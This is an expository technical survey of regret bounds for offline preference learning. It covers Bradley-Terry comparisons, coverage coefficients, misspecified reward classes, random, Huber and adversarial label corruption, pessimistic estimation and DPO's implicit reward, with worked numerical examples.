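# Regret bounds for offline preference learning with misspecified reward classes and corrupted labels

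## Offline preference learning and its three sources of error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that adjust a language model to people's preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. An algorithm fits a numerical score, the reward, to those judgements, then changes the model to produce higher-scoring responses. In the offline version, the comparisons are collected beforehand and stay fixed, so the algorithm cannot obtain new judgements on responses that the updated model produces more often but that are rare in the data.

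The theory of offline RLHF bounds how much true reward the trained model loses. Its usual theorems assume that some function in the learner's reward class equals the true reward and that the labels follow people's real preferences. Both assumptions are doubtful, because a reward model has a fixed architecture that may be unable to express what people care about, and labellers make mistakes or, in the worst case, someone tampers with their answers. When either assumption fails, the bound usually gains a term that more data does not remove. The open questions are then how fast that term grows as the policy moves away from the data, and whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

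### The setting

In this theory, a language model is a policy π that assigns to each prompt x a probability distribution over responses a. A whole response counts as one action and nothing carries over from one prompt to the next, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) set out the standard version in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Prompts come from a fixed distribution. For each of n prompts, a reference policy π_ref, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, generates two responses a and b independently of each other, and a person marks one as preferred.

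The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links these labels to a true reward r*(x, a) between 0 and some R_max:

P(a preferred to b, given x) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal reward split the votes evenly. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SquareχPO* that the model requires preferences to be transitive. If a majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no reward function can reproduce the votes. Theorems for such cyclic preferences replace the reward with a game between policies and define success differently. Most work on misspecified rewards keeps the Bradley-Terry model and studies the effects of other errors.

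The learner starts with a reward class, which is a set of candidate reward functions, such as those that one neural network can represent with different weights. It usually first uses maximum likelihood to pick the candidate r̂ under which the observed labels are most probable. It then looks for a policy with high expected r̂, usually minus a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from π_ref, which discourages policies that differ greatly from π_ref. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the two steps by defining the reward in terms of the policy, as β times log(π/π_ref), so the learner starts with a class of policies instead of a class of rewards.

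Realizability is the assumption that the true reward belongs to the reward class or, for DPO, that the policy encoding that reward belongs to the policy class. Huang and colleagues treat the two forms as equivalent because each policy corresponds to a reward and vice versa.

Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy. The regret of the learned policy π̂ against a comparator policy π* is

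J(π*) − J(π̂).

The comparator can be the best policy or a weaker one, and an example from Huang and colleagues shows why theorists leave the choice open. One prompt has four responses. The reference policy gives a₀ probability 1/2, gives a₁ and a₂ 1/(2n) each, and gives a₃ the rest. The reward class contains two functions. Both assign 1/2 to a₀ and 0 to a₃, but one assigns 1 to a₁ and 0 to a₂, and the other does the reverse. The n comparisons involve 2n draws, each with a 1/n chance of landing on a₁ or a₂, so for large n about 13.5% of datasets contain neither. On such a dataset both reward functions have the same likelihood, so no method can compete with whichever rare response is the good one. It is still reasonable to expect a method to compete with a₀, which makes up about half the data.

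### Comparisons identify only reward differences

The Bradley-Terry formula depends on r* only through the difference r*(x, a) − r*(x, b). Adding any function b(x) of the prompt to every response's reward leaves all label probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine b(x).

The term b(x) drops out of the regret because the comparator and the learned policy face the same prompts, so it adds the same amount to both expected rewards. It also doesn't change the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. For example, a reward model that subtracts two points from the true reward of every answer to a medical question still ranks the answers to that question correctly. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, therefore require realizability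 only up to a function of the prompt.

A sensible measure of error first removes this free part. Let e(x, a) = r̂(x, a) − r*(x, a). For each prompt, Lee and colleagues subtract the average of e over responses from π_ref, which they call centring. This preserves reward differences between responses to the same prompt. It also relates the error to pairwise data, because for two independent responses from π_ref, the mean squared error in the reward difference is twice the mean squared centred error.

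Linear rewards need the same care. Suppose r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩, where φ is a known list of d features and θ is an unknown list of weights. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with one prompt and two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The responses differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first, and the value of either response on its own is completely uncertain. This uncertainty vanishes if the analyst subtracts a reference vector, here (1, 0), and asks only how much better one response is than the other. Later linear analyses do much the same by subtracting the expected reward of a baseline policy.

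### Three measures of coverage

A coverage coefficient compares the weight a policy puts on responses with their weight in the data. It has several versions, whose values can differ by orders of magnitude.

The crudest is the maximum density ratio,

C_∞ = the largest value of π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) over all prompts and responses.

A gentler version averages the same ratio over the responses that the policy itself produces:

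C^π = E_π( π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ).

C^π equals 1 when π = π_ref, and C^π − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, the mean squared deviation of the density ratio π/π_ref from 1 under π_ref. For a policy that always gives one fixed response to a prompt, C^π is one over the probability of that response under π_ref. C^π never exceeds the maximum density ratio and is often far below it. For example, if a policy behaves like π_ref 99% of the time and otherwise produces one response that has a one-in-a-million probability under π_ref, its maximum density ratio is about 10,000, while C^π is about 101.

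For linear rewards, a third measure takes the features into account. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) uses a relative condition number, κ. For each direction w in the space of weights, the definition compares two mean squared values of ⟨w, φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′)⟩. The first draws a from the comparator and a′ from a baseline policy, and the second draws both responses from the policy that produced the data. κ is the largest ratio of the first value to the second. A mistake in θ causes errors in the predicted reward differences, and κ bounds how many times larger the mean squared error can be under the comparator and baseline than under the data policy.

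κ can be much smaller than the density ratio. Let π_ref choose uniformly among 1,000 responses whose single feature is evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and let the comparator always choose the response at 1. The density ratio is 1,000. The mean squared feature difference is about 1/6 between two data responses and about 1/3 between the comparator's response and a data response, so κ is about 2. Even if a response is rare in the data, its reward relative to other responses can be estimated well because comparisons among those responses provide information about the slope. Kim and colleagues likewise bound their coverage coefficient for feature covariances by the maximum density ratio and note that it may be much smaller. These gains require the reward to be linear in the features.

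Theorems also differ in which policies the data must cover. Under single-policy coverage, the bound contains only the comparator's coefficient. All-policy coverage is a far stronger condition because it requires a moderate coefficient for every policy the learner might output. The KL penalty does not guarantee all-policy coverage because, according to Huang and colleagues, the optimal penalized policy can have a density ratio of order exp(R_max/β), which is about 22,000 at R_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

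### From reward error to regret

Most upper bounds in this field contain the same short calculation. Suppose the fitted reward has mean squared error ε² under the data, so that E_ref(e²) = ε², where E_ref averages over prompts and over responses from π_ref. The error that matters to another policy π is its average under π. A change of measure rewrites that average in terms of the data:

E_π(e) = E_ref( (π/π_ref) · e ).

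By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

|E_π(e)| ≤ √E_ref((π/π_ref)²) · √E_ref(e²) = √(C^π ε²).

The last step holds because averaging the squared ratio under π_ref is the same as averaging the ratio under π, which is the definition of C^π. Now split the regret by adding and subtracting the fitted reward:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*(r* − r̂) + ( E_π*(r̂) − E_π̂(r̂) ) + E_π̂(r̂ − r*).

If π̂ maximizes the fitted reward, the middle term is at most zero. The inequality above covers the other two, and so

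regret ≤ √(C^π* ε²) + √(C^π̂ ε²).

The analyst can keep the comparator's coefficient small by choosing a comparator that the data cover. The learned policy's coefficient is harder to control, because the algorithm picks π̂ for its high estimated reward r̂, and that estimate may be high because it is wrong. Without further precautions, the bound has to allow for the worst π̂, so it depends on all-policy coverage. The standard way to keep only the comparator's coefficient is pessimism, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over all rewards that are plausible given the data.

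Lee and colleagues get a slightly sharper result by centring the error so that its average under π_ref is zero for each prompt. This lets them replace the ratio π/π_ref by its deviation from 1, and C by C − 1. If γ² bounds the mean squared centred error, the greedy policy has regret at most 2γ√(C − 1). Here C is a restricted all-policy coefficient, defined as the average over prompts of the largest value of 1/π_ref among responses that some reward in the class ranks first. Their pessimistic policy satisfies the same inequality with C replaced by the averaged coefficient of the optimal policy. For a policy identical to π_ref, the sharper form correctly gives zero, since C − 1 and the error in relative reward are both zero.

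Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that regret of order √(Cε²) is the best possible when nothing is known about the reward model except its mean squared error. Knowing more about the error can change this result.

### A worked example with 1,000 responses

Take a single prompt with 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely under π_ref. The reward model is exact on 990 of them and 0.5 too high on the remaining ten. Its mean squared error is

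ε² = (10/1,000) × 0.5² = 0.0025,

a root-mean-square error of 0.05. Now consider a policy that chooses uniformly among the ten. It gives each a probability of 1/10 where the data gave 1/1,000, so the density ratio is 100 on every response it uses, and the maximum and averaged coefficients coincide at C = 100. The bound on its error is √(100 × 0.0025) = 0.5, which is exactly the error it meets. Cauchy-Schwarz loses nothing here, because the error is large precisely where the density ratio is large and zero elsewhere.

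To calculate the regret, suppose the true reward is 0.75 on the 990 ordinary responses and 0.3 on the other ten, which the reward model therefore scores at 0.8. A learner that maximizes the reward model's score will pick from the ten and earn a true reward of 0.3, so its regret against a policy spread over the ordinary responses is 0.45. The general bound gives about 0.55 because it also allows for a small error on the comparator, whose actual error is zero. The reference policy has a true expected reward of 0.7455, so optimization has made the policy much worse than it was at the start.

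Ordinary validation would barely detect this error. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one of the ten responses, and the model predicts the label probabilities of all other pairs perfectly. On the affected pairs, it gives the bad response a 51% chance of winning, when the true chance is 39%. This raises the average log-loss over all pairs, the quantity that maximum likelihood minimizes, by about 0.0006 from a baseline of about 0.69.

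A second reward model with the same root-mean-square error could be off by 0.05 on every response, too high on some and too low on others. Every policy's average error is then at most 0.05, whichever responses it chooses. The bound √(C^π ε²) still gives 0.5 for any policy that chooses uniformly among ten responses, because the two models have the same mean squared error. Much of the later theory depends on what a learner can do with the difference between these models.

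### Estimation error

The fitted reward r̂ can differ from the truth for three reasons. Let r̄ be the function in the class that maximum likelihood would settle on given unlimited honest comparisons, and r̃ the function it would settle on given unlimited corrupted ones. Then

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r̃) + (r̃ − r̄) + (r̄ − r*).

The three parts of the error are estimation error, the effect of label corruption, and misspecification. Root-mean-square errors obey the triangle inequality, so each part is multiplied by √C in the calculation above. This split requires a corruption process with a stable long-run distribution, and an adversary who reacts to the particular dataset requires a separate argument. Any of the three could have caused the ten bad scores in the example, and the remedy depends on which one did.

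Estimation error comes from having finitely many comparisons, and it produces the statistical term of a regret bound, which goes to zero as the number of comparisons n grows. For a linear reward class, Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the maximum-likelihood weights by a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. They measure this error in a data-dependent norm whose square is the average, over the compared pairs, of the squared error in the predicted reward difference, so the bound supplies the kind of ε that the change of measure requires. For a finite class, Huang and colleagues obtain a mean squared error in reward differences proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by n. In both cases the regret shrinks like √(C/n), where C is the appropriate coverage coefficient, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

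In all analyses of this type, the constants grow exponentially with the range of the reward, and Huang and colleagues regard this as intrinsic to Bradley-Terry. The growth comes from the slope of σ, which is 0.25 at a reward difference of 0 and below 0.007 at a difference of 5. So when one response wins nearly every vote, the votes give almost no information about how much better it is.

Coverage also sets a lower bound on the statistical term. Kim and colleagues prove that on some problems, once n is large enough, no learner that receives only pairs from the base policy can bring the KL divergence from the target policy below the order of C/n. Here C is the largest coverage coefficient for feature covariances among base policies within a given distance of the target. A learner that collects comparisons from its own policy as it improves is not subject to this limit, which is the main theoretical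 argument against working offline.

### Misspecification: average and maximum error

A reward class is misspecified when no function in it equals the true reward plus a function of the prompt alone. In the running example, suppose the ten bad responses are long, well formatted and wrong, and every function in the class depends only on length and format. More comparisons would then help identify the best fit within the class but would not reduce that fit's error.

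The distance from the truth to the class has two common definitions. The average misspecification error is

ε_avg = the smallest value of √E_ref((r − r*)²) over all r in the class,

and Lee and colleagues work with its square. The maximum misspecification error,

ε_max = the smallest value, over all r in the class, of the largest |r(x, a) − r*(x, a)|,

takes the worst prompt and response. *Uniform misspecification* is another name for it, which *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses for contextual bandits. Since an average cannot exceed a maximum, ε_avg ≤ ε_max. If the closest available functions were the two reward models of the example, each alone in its class, both classes would have ε_avg = 0.05, but ε_max would be 0.5 for one and 0.05 for the other.

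For preference data, both definitions should allow an arbitrary function of the prompt to be added to the reward. Otherwise they include harmless errors. Lee and colleagues study a case where ε_avg is positive only because of a prompt-only term, and fitting reward differences removes that term's effect entirely.

A small ε_avg is the weaker promise, because it refers to the data distribution and says nothing about rare responses. A small ε_max guarantees that at least one function in the class stays accurate for every policy. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, adopt it for this reason. They study ordinary regression, where the learner observes noisy values instead of comparisons and then faces a new distribution with maximum density ratio C_∞. For least squares over a finite class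 F, the squared error under the new distribution is at most of order

C_∞ · ε_max² + C_∞ · log(|F|/δ)/n.

The second term is statistical. The first does not depend on n, and its factor C_∞ is what Amortila and colleagues call misspecification amplification, meaning that the fixed error of the class grows with the distance between the old distribution and the new. Ignoring constants, with ε_max = 0.05 and log(|F|/δ) = 10, the two terms are equal at n = 4,000. Beyond that point, more data reduce the bound very little, whatever the value of C_∞. The factor is surprising because the class contains a function whose squared error is at most ε_max² under every distribution, but least squares may fail to select it.

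### Three models of label corruption

Corruption leaves the reward class alone and changes the labels. The mildest model is random flips, in which each label reverses independently with the same probability ρ < 1/2. If the true chance that a beats b is p, the observed chance becomes

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p).

The margin over 1/2 shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ but keeps its sign, so the better response is still preferred in the majority of labels. A learner who knows ρ can correct the distortion exactly, and the only drawback is needing more data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume a known rate in their theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. The rate is known when the collector deliberately flips labels to protect the labellers' privacy. Under randomized response, the standard scheme for this, a privacy parameter of 1 reverses about 27%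 of labels.

In *SquareχPO*, Zhou and colleagues apply Huber label corruption, a model from robust statistics, to preference data. Each label independently has probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution, which may differ from one comparison to the next. Random flips are the special case in which that distribution is the true one reversed. In general, though, corruption can reverse the majority preference. If a truly beats b 55% of the time and a tenth of the labels are corrupted to always favour b, the observed share for a is 49.5%. Even with unlimited data, a learner would estimate that b is slightly better, and without outside information it could not distinguish this from a true preference for b. The resulting error therefore does not shrink as n grows.

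Under strong corruption, an adversary inspects the finished dataset and then alters a fraction α of the samples. Unlike in Huber corruption, the adversary chooses which samples to alter. With 10,000 comparisons over the 1,000 equally likely responses in the example, each response appears in about 20. An adversary with α = 0.2% can alter 20 labels, enough to decide nearly every comparison that involves one chosen response. Huber corruption at the same rate would affect, on average, 0.04 of those labels.

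Papers on strong corruption differ in what the adversary can change. Zhou and colleagues, in their unified analysis of RLHF and DPO, let the adversary change up to αn labels but not the prompts or responses. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow changes to whole comparisons, including the responses. They call their model Huber contamination, but their adversary inspects the data before acting, which makes it strong corruption in the sense used here. An adversary who can rewrite responses also distorts the feature covariances that a learner uses to judge its own coverage, so Mandal and colleagues estimate those covariances robustly before fitting any reward.

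## Pessimistic reward estimation when the reward class is wrong

Pessimism removes the need for all-policy coverage, but the argument for it requires the true reward to be among those still plausible given the comparisons. This is not guaranteed when the reward class is misspecified.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues analyse the method for linear rewards ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩ with d features. The learner starts from the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂. It then works out how thoroughly the comparisons cover each direction in the space of weights. If z_i is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, the matrix

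M = (1/n) · (z₁z₁ᵀ + … + z_n z_nᵀ) + λI

holds this information, where λ is a small positive number that takes care of directions without any comparisons. The next step is the confidence set, an ellipsoid of weights around θ̂:

‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ w, with w = c · √((d + log(1/δ))/(s²n) + λB²).

Here ‖u‖_M means √(uᵀMu), c is a constant and B bounds the length of the weight vector. The factor s is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward difference the class allows, so w grows exponentially with the reward range. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the data cover well and long in the others, and it contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.

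Finally, the learner computes each policy's worst value over the ellipsoid and picks the policy for which this value is highest. Write m(π) for the average feature vector of the responses that π gives. The worst value has a closed form:

Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, m(π) − v⟩ − w · ‖m(π) − v‖_(M⁻¹).

The reference vector v limits the penalty to relative rewards and shifts every policy's true value by the same constant. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

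The resulting guarantee is

regret ≤ 2w · ‖m(π*) − v‖_(M⁻¹).

The norm on the right is a coverage coefficient for linear features that involves only the comparator π*. To prove the bound, Zhu and colleagues split the regret into three differences, much as for a greedy policy. The difference that required all-policy coverage in the greedy case is now Ĵ(π̂) minus the true value of π̂. This cannot be positive, because Ĵ(π̂) is a minimum over a set of rewards that contains the true one. They also show that if Λ bounds the coverage coefficient, every method has worst-case regret of at least order Λ√(d/n).

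Their example of greedy failure has one prompt and four responses, with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data contain n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one of a₂ with a₃. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ is informative about the first weight. With probability 27%, that comparison favors a₂, the worse response. Maximum likelihood then makes the first weight positive, and the greedy policy chooses a₁ or a₂, which loses at least 1. The expected regret therefore stays above 0.1 however large n is.

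A pessimistic learner avoids this mistake. With v = 0, the value of a₃ is 0 under every candidate. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the worst-case values of a₁ and a₂ are at most −0.9 and −1, so the learner rejects both. The choice between a₃ and a₄ depends on the second weight, which the learner can estimate accurately from n − 1 comparisons, so the regret shrinks like 1/√n.

For rewards that are not linear in θ, the same analysis leaves an error that grows with the curvature of the reward in θ and does not vanish with n. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether it can be removed. The set can also be defined by likelihood instead of by weights. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) states this version and credits it to earlier work by Zhan and colleagues. The set contains every reward in the class whose average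 log-loss is within a chosen threshold ζ of the best, and the policy maximizes its worst-case advantage over the data-collecting policy. Searching such a set is intractable for neural networks, so Kang and Oh replace it with a game in which a reward model is trained to lower the policy's advantage, with a penalty for departing from the fitted reward differences. This removes the explicit set but still requires choosing the strength of the penalty.

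### What the fit converges to

With unlimited data, the average log-loss of a candidate reward equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities. Zhu and colleagues derive this identity to show that the true reward minimizes the loss. If the class does not contain the true reward, the identity implies that the fit converges to the class member with the smallest average divergence. This average weights each pair of responses by its frequency in the data, so the fit depends most on frequent pairs.

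Suppose one prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards 0, 1 and −1. The only feature is length, coded 0, 1 and 2, and the reward class consists of the functions θ · length. Short is compared with medium in 99% of the comparisons, and medium with long in the other 1%. Both pairs differ by one unit of length, so the fit depends only on the overall share of votes for the longer answer. That share is 0.99 × 73.1% + 0.01 × 11.9% = 72.5%, and θ̂ converges to 0.97. The fitted rewards are 0, 0.97 and 1.94, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. If the two frequencies were swapped, θ̂ would converge to −1.94.

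Pessimistic maximum likelihood does not help here. With the short answer as the reference, the matrix M is 1 (for λ near 0), and the worst-case values are 0 for short, 0.97 − w for medium and 2 × (0.97 − w) for long. While w exceeds 0.97, the learner chooses the short answer and has regret 1. As n grows, w shrinks like 1/√n, and once it drops below 0.97 the learner switches permanently to the long answer, with regret 2. At n = 100,000, the long answer has lost about 880 of its roughly 1,000 comparisons with medium, but the learner still chooses it because the penalty accounts for uncertainty about θ, and almost none remains.

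*Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) proves a general bound with this behaviour for linear classes and observed numerical rewards. The learner subtracts a penalty of order √(d/n) times a coverage norm and does not account for misspecification. Its regret is at most the sum of three terms: the error of the best linear fit on the comparator's responses, the error of that fit on the learned policy's responses, and a statistical term that depends only on the comparator's coverage. Pessimism removes the learned policy from the statistical term, but the approximation error still depends on that policy. In the example, the fit is off by 0.03 on the medium answer and by 2.94 on the long one, which the learner picks.

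### Widening the set

A larger ellipsoid of weights cannot contain the true reward function, because no weight vector represents it. In the example, the fitted reward differences have a root-mean-square error of 0.30 over the compared pairs. Adding 0.30 to w would still leave the long answer ranked first. Two ways of widening the set do restore a guarantee.

One approach is to admit functions outside the class. The plausible set then contains every reward function, linear or not, whose differences over the compared pairs deviate from the fitted differences by at most w in root mean square. Only 1% of the pairs compare medium with long, so the fitted difference between those two can be wrong by as much as 10w. The worst-case values become 0 for short, 0.97 − 1.005w for medium and 1.94 − 10.05w for long. At w = 0.30 they are about 0, 0.67 and −1.1, so a learner who must choose a single answer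 picks medium, which is the best.

When both responses come independently from π_ref, the same idea gives the pessimistic policy of Lee and colleagues, with a penalty of w√(C^π − 1), where C^π is the averaged density ratio and w now refers to the centred error. Their guarantee requires w to be at least the total error of the fit, which is the statistical error plus ε_avg, up to constants. Substituting this width into their bound gives a regret of order

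(statistical error + ε_avg) · √(C^π* − 1).

The first part vanishes as n grows. The second is the permanent cost of misspecification, and the comparator's coverage multiplies it.

The other repair keeps the set inside the class and relies on the maximum error. Suppose some member r_u of the class is within ε_max of the truth on every response. Write V_r(π) for the value of π under r minus the value of π_ref under r, and let the set contain r_u. Moving from r_u to r* changes the value of each of the two policies by at most ε_max, so

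worst-case V(π̂) ≤ V_(r_u)(π̂) ≤ V_(r*)(π̂) + 2ε_max.

For the comparator, suppose that every member of the set has a root-mean-square centred error of at most w. The change of measure then puts its worst-case value at most w√(C^π* − 1) below its true value. Since π̂ has the highest worst-case value,

regret ≤ 2ε_max + w · √(C^π* − 1).

To keep r_u in the set, the likelihood threshold ζ must exceed its statistical value by up to ε_max²/2. This is because r_u errs by at most 2ε_max on any reward difference, and the KL divergence between two logistic probabilities is at most one eighth of the squared gap between their reward differences. The width w then grows in proportion to ε_max. r_u itself adds only 2ε_max to the regret, but the wider set also contains other candidates that agree with r_u on the data and differ from it on the comparator's responses, and coverage multiplies that disagreement.

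In the length example, the uniformly closest line has slope −0.5 and an error of 0.75 everywhere. An ellipsoid wide enough to contain this line gives the medium answer a worst-case value of −0.5 or less, so the learner chooses the short answer and has a regret of 1, even though the guarantee holds.

The regret from other kinds of fixed error also grows with the coverage coefficient. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies H-step tasks with one label per trajectory. Its pessimistic method allows a squared error ε in the class of value functions, which predict future reward. This error adds a term of order √(H · C · ε) to the regret bound, where the coverage coefficient C is the comparator's maximum density ratio over states and actions. The method still requires the true reward to be in the reward class.

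For the average error, no algorithm can escape the factor √C. Lee and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least

(1/48) · ( √C · ε_avg + R_max · √(C · log₂|F|/N) ),

where F is the reward class, N is the number of observed numerical rewards, and C bounds the averaged coverage coefficient of every deterministic policy. Knowing ε_avg in advance does not help. In their construction each prompt has two responses, the rarer of which has probability 1/C. On a large group of prompts, every function in the class rates the two responses equally, while in truth the rarer one is slightly better or slightly worse. The direction varies from prompt to prompt, and the number of such prompts grows with N, so the learner never sees one often enough to learn its direction.

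On these problems ε_max equals √(2C) · ε_avg, so the lower bound is on the order of ε_max. Lee and colleagues point out that the result does not rule out a method that avoids amplification when the maximum error is small.

### Why the width must be known in advance

The width w is an input to the algorithm. In the length example with functions outside the class admitted, the learner picks the long answer if w is below 0.11, the medium one if w is between 0.11 and 0.96, and the short one if w is larger. The correct value of 0.30 is well inside the middle range, so a rough estimate is enough. But a width that reflects only sampling error falls below that range as the number of comparisons n grows. If w were √(10/n) and the fit had already settled, the learner would choose correctly from about 11 to about 870 comparisons, and beyond that it would always choose the long answer, which is the worst.

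A width w that is too large makes the data useless, a difficulty Lee and colleagues describe for their own method. For regression on numerical rewards over a finite class, w² contains the term 2ε_avg², so the learner needs an upper bound on the misspecification as well as knowledge of π_ref. The bound ε_avg² ≤ 2F² + 2R_max² always holds, where F is here the largest absolute value of any function in the class, but they warn that it may be far too crude. With F = R_max = 1, it makes w at least 2.8. A policy that always gives a response with probability 1/2 under π_ref then incurs a penalty of at least 2.8, although true rewards, which here lie between −1 and 1, can differ by at most 2. The choice of policy therefore depends mainly on coverage and hardly at all on the fitted reward. Lee, Tucker and colleagues note that an earlier pessimistic algorithm for general function classes also needed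 the approximation error in advance.

### Pointwise and pairwise regression

The width needs no allowance for misspecification that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the true reward is f*(x, a) + b(x), where f* is in the class and b is an arbitrary function of the prompt. Lee and colleagues compare two ways to fit such a reward from numerical scores for several responses per prompt. Pointwise regression fits the scores, while pairwise regression fits the differences between scores for the same prompt, so b(x) cancels.

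For a finite class, the pointwise error bound contains 2ε_avg², while the pairwise bound contains no misspecification term. This extra error can make pointwise regression reverse a ranking. Suppose two prompts are equally common, a₁ scores 1/8 higher than a₂ on both, and every response to the first prompt scores an extra 3/4. The data policy chooses a₁ 25% of the time on the first prompt and 75% of the time on the second, so a₁ has a lower average score (0.31) than a₂ (0.56). The class contains two functions: f*, which omits the bonus but has the correct difference between a₁ and a₂, and a function that assigns each response its average score. The second function has a mean squared error of 0.11, against 0.28 for f*, so pointwise regression selects it and ranks a₂ above a₁ on both prompts. With 100 prompts in the sample, this happens with a probability of more than 99.9%. Pairwise regression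 selects f* once the sample includes scores for both a₁ and a₂ on the same prompt.

For linear classes, pointwise regression can have lower regret than pairwise regression. Differencing discards absolute scores, which are informative if the class is correct, and it depends on having responses to the same prompt that differ in the features that matter. If π_ref rarely produces such contrasts, the pairwise estimate has higher variance. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 200 prompts and eight responses to each. Without a prompt-only term, pointwise regression had lower regret in all eight problem instances at every nonzero frequency of informative contrasts they tried. When that frequency was 2%, pairwise regression had lower regret once the prompt-only term was large enough.

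They also trained linear scorers on the internal representations of a small Llama model, using each of three published reward models in turn as the source of true scores. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, pairwise regression had significantly lower regret under all three. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

A Bradley-Terry fit uses reward differences, so it has this protection automatically, although Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same variance trade-off holds for its logistic loss. Any misspecification that remains in preference data depends on the response, as in the length example, and differencing does not reduce it.

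### Can offline data reveal the misspecification?

The learner cannot determine the misspecification from the log-loss on held-out comparisons alone, because by the identity above this loss is the sum of the misspecification and the randomness of the labels, both of which are unknown. If a richer reward class lowers the held-out loss, the improvement is a lower bound on the original class's error, but pessimism needs an upper bound.

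A learner could instead run the method with several classes and use the data to choose among the resulting policies. In ordinary prediction, choosing with held-out data is almost optimal. Lee, Tucker and colleagues prove that in offline policy learning no algorithm can optimally balance approximation error, statistical complexity and coverage together, although an algorithm can balance any two if it ignores the third. Estimating each candidate policy's value from the same data doesn't solve the problem either, because the estimates usually require another model class, whose error is also unknown.

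With one label per prompt, misspecification can be undetectable. Suppose every prompt in the data appears once, with two equally likely responses, and every reward function in the class gives them equal reward. In one case, the class is right. In another, one of the two responses is better by 1, and an independent fair coin toss for each prompt decides which. Each label is a fair coin flip in both cases, so the datasets have the same distribution and no test can tell the cases apart, even though ε_avg is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

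Repeated labels can. Let two people independently label the same pair, write y₁ and y₂ for their votes (1 if a wins, 0 otherwise), and let p and q be the true and the predicted probability that a wins. Then

E[(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)] = (p − q)²,

and averaging the product over many pairs estimates the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities without any knowledge of how noisy the labels are. The estimate converges slowly. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, ten of them overrated by 0.5, the true average is 0.0003 while each product is close to +0.25 or −0.25. About 2.8 million doubly labelled pairs would be needed to put the expected estimate two standard errors above zero. With 10,000 pairs, an upper limit two standard errors above the true value corresponds to a root-mean-square reward error of about 0.2, four times the actual 0.05. A pessimistic learner could use that limit as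 its width, at the price of a penalty four times larger than necessary.

This procedure estimates the average error over the data and cannot bound ε_max. Changing the true reward of a response that never appears in the comparisons can make ε_max arbitrarily large without changing any label. Any finite value for ε_max is therefore an assumption about the reward class.

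## Direct preference optimization when the policy class is too small

Direct preference optimization (DPO) represents rewards through a class of policies, so a policy class that is too small causes the same problem as a misspecified reward class.

### How a policy class becomes a reward class

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a shortcut for the usual two-stage procedure of reward fitting and KL-penalized optimization. Suppose for a moment that the learner knows the true reward r*. For each prompt, define

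π_β(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r*(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this definition shows that every policy π satisfies

E_π(r*) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π_β).

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π = π_β. So π_β is the optimal regularized policy. Solving its definition for the reward gives

r*(x, a) = β log( π_β(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) + β log Z(x).

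The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the reward differences in the Bradley-Terry model. A policy π_θ with parameters θ therefore predicts labels as if the reward were

r_θ(x, a) = β log( π_θ(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ),

which is called its implicit reward. For each comparison in which a beats b, the DPO loss contains the term −log σ(r_θ(x, a) − r_θ(x, b)). Minimizing the sum is maximum likelihood over the implicit rewards of the policy class, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

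*Direct Preference Optimization* states that expressing the reward through the policy loses no generality. This is correct if the policy class contains every possible distribution over responses. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so its implicit rewards cover only a low-dimensional surface in the space of all reward functions. If the class lacks π_β, the true reward is not on that surface, even after adding a function of the prompt.

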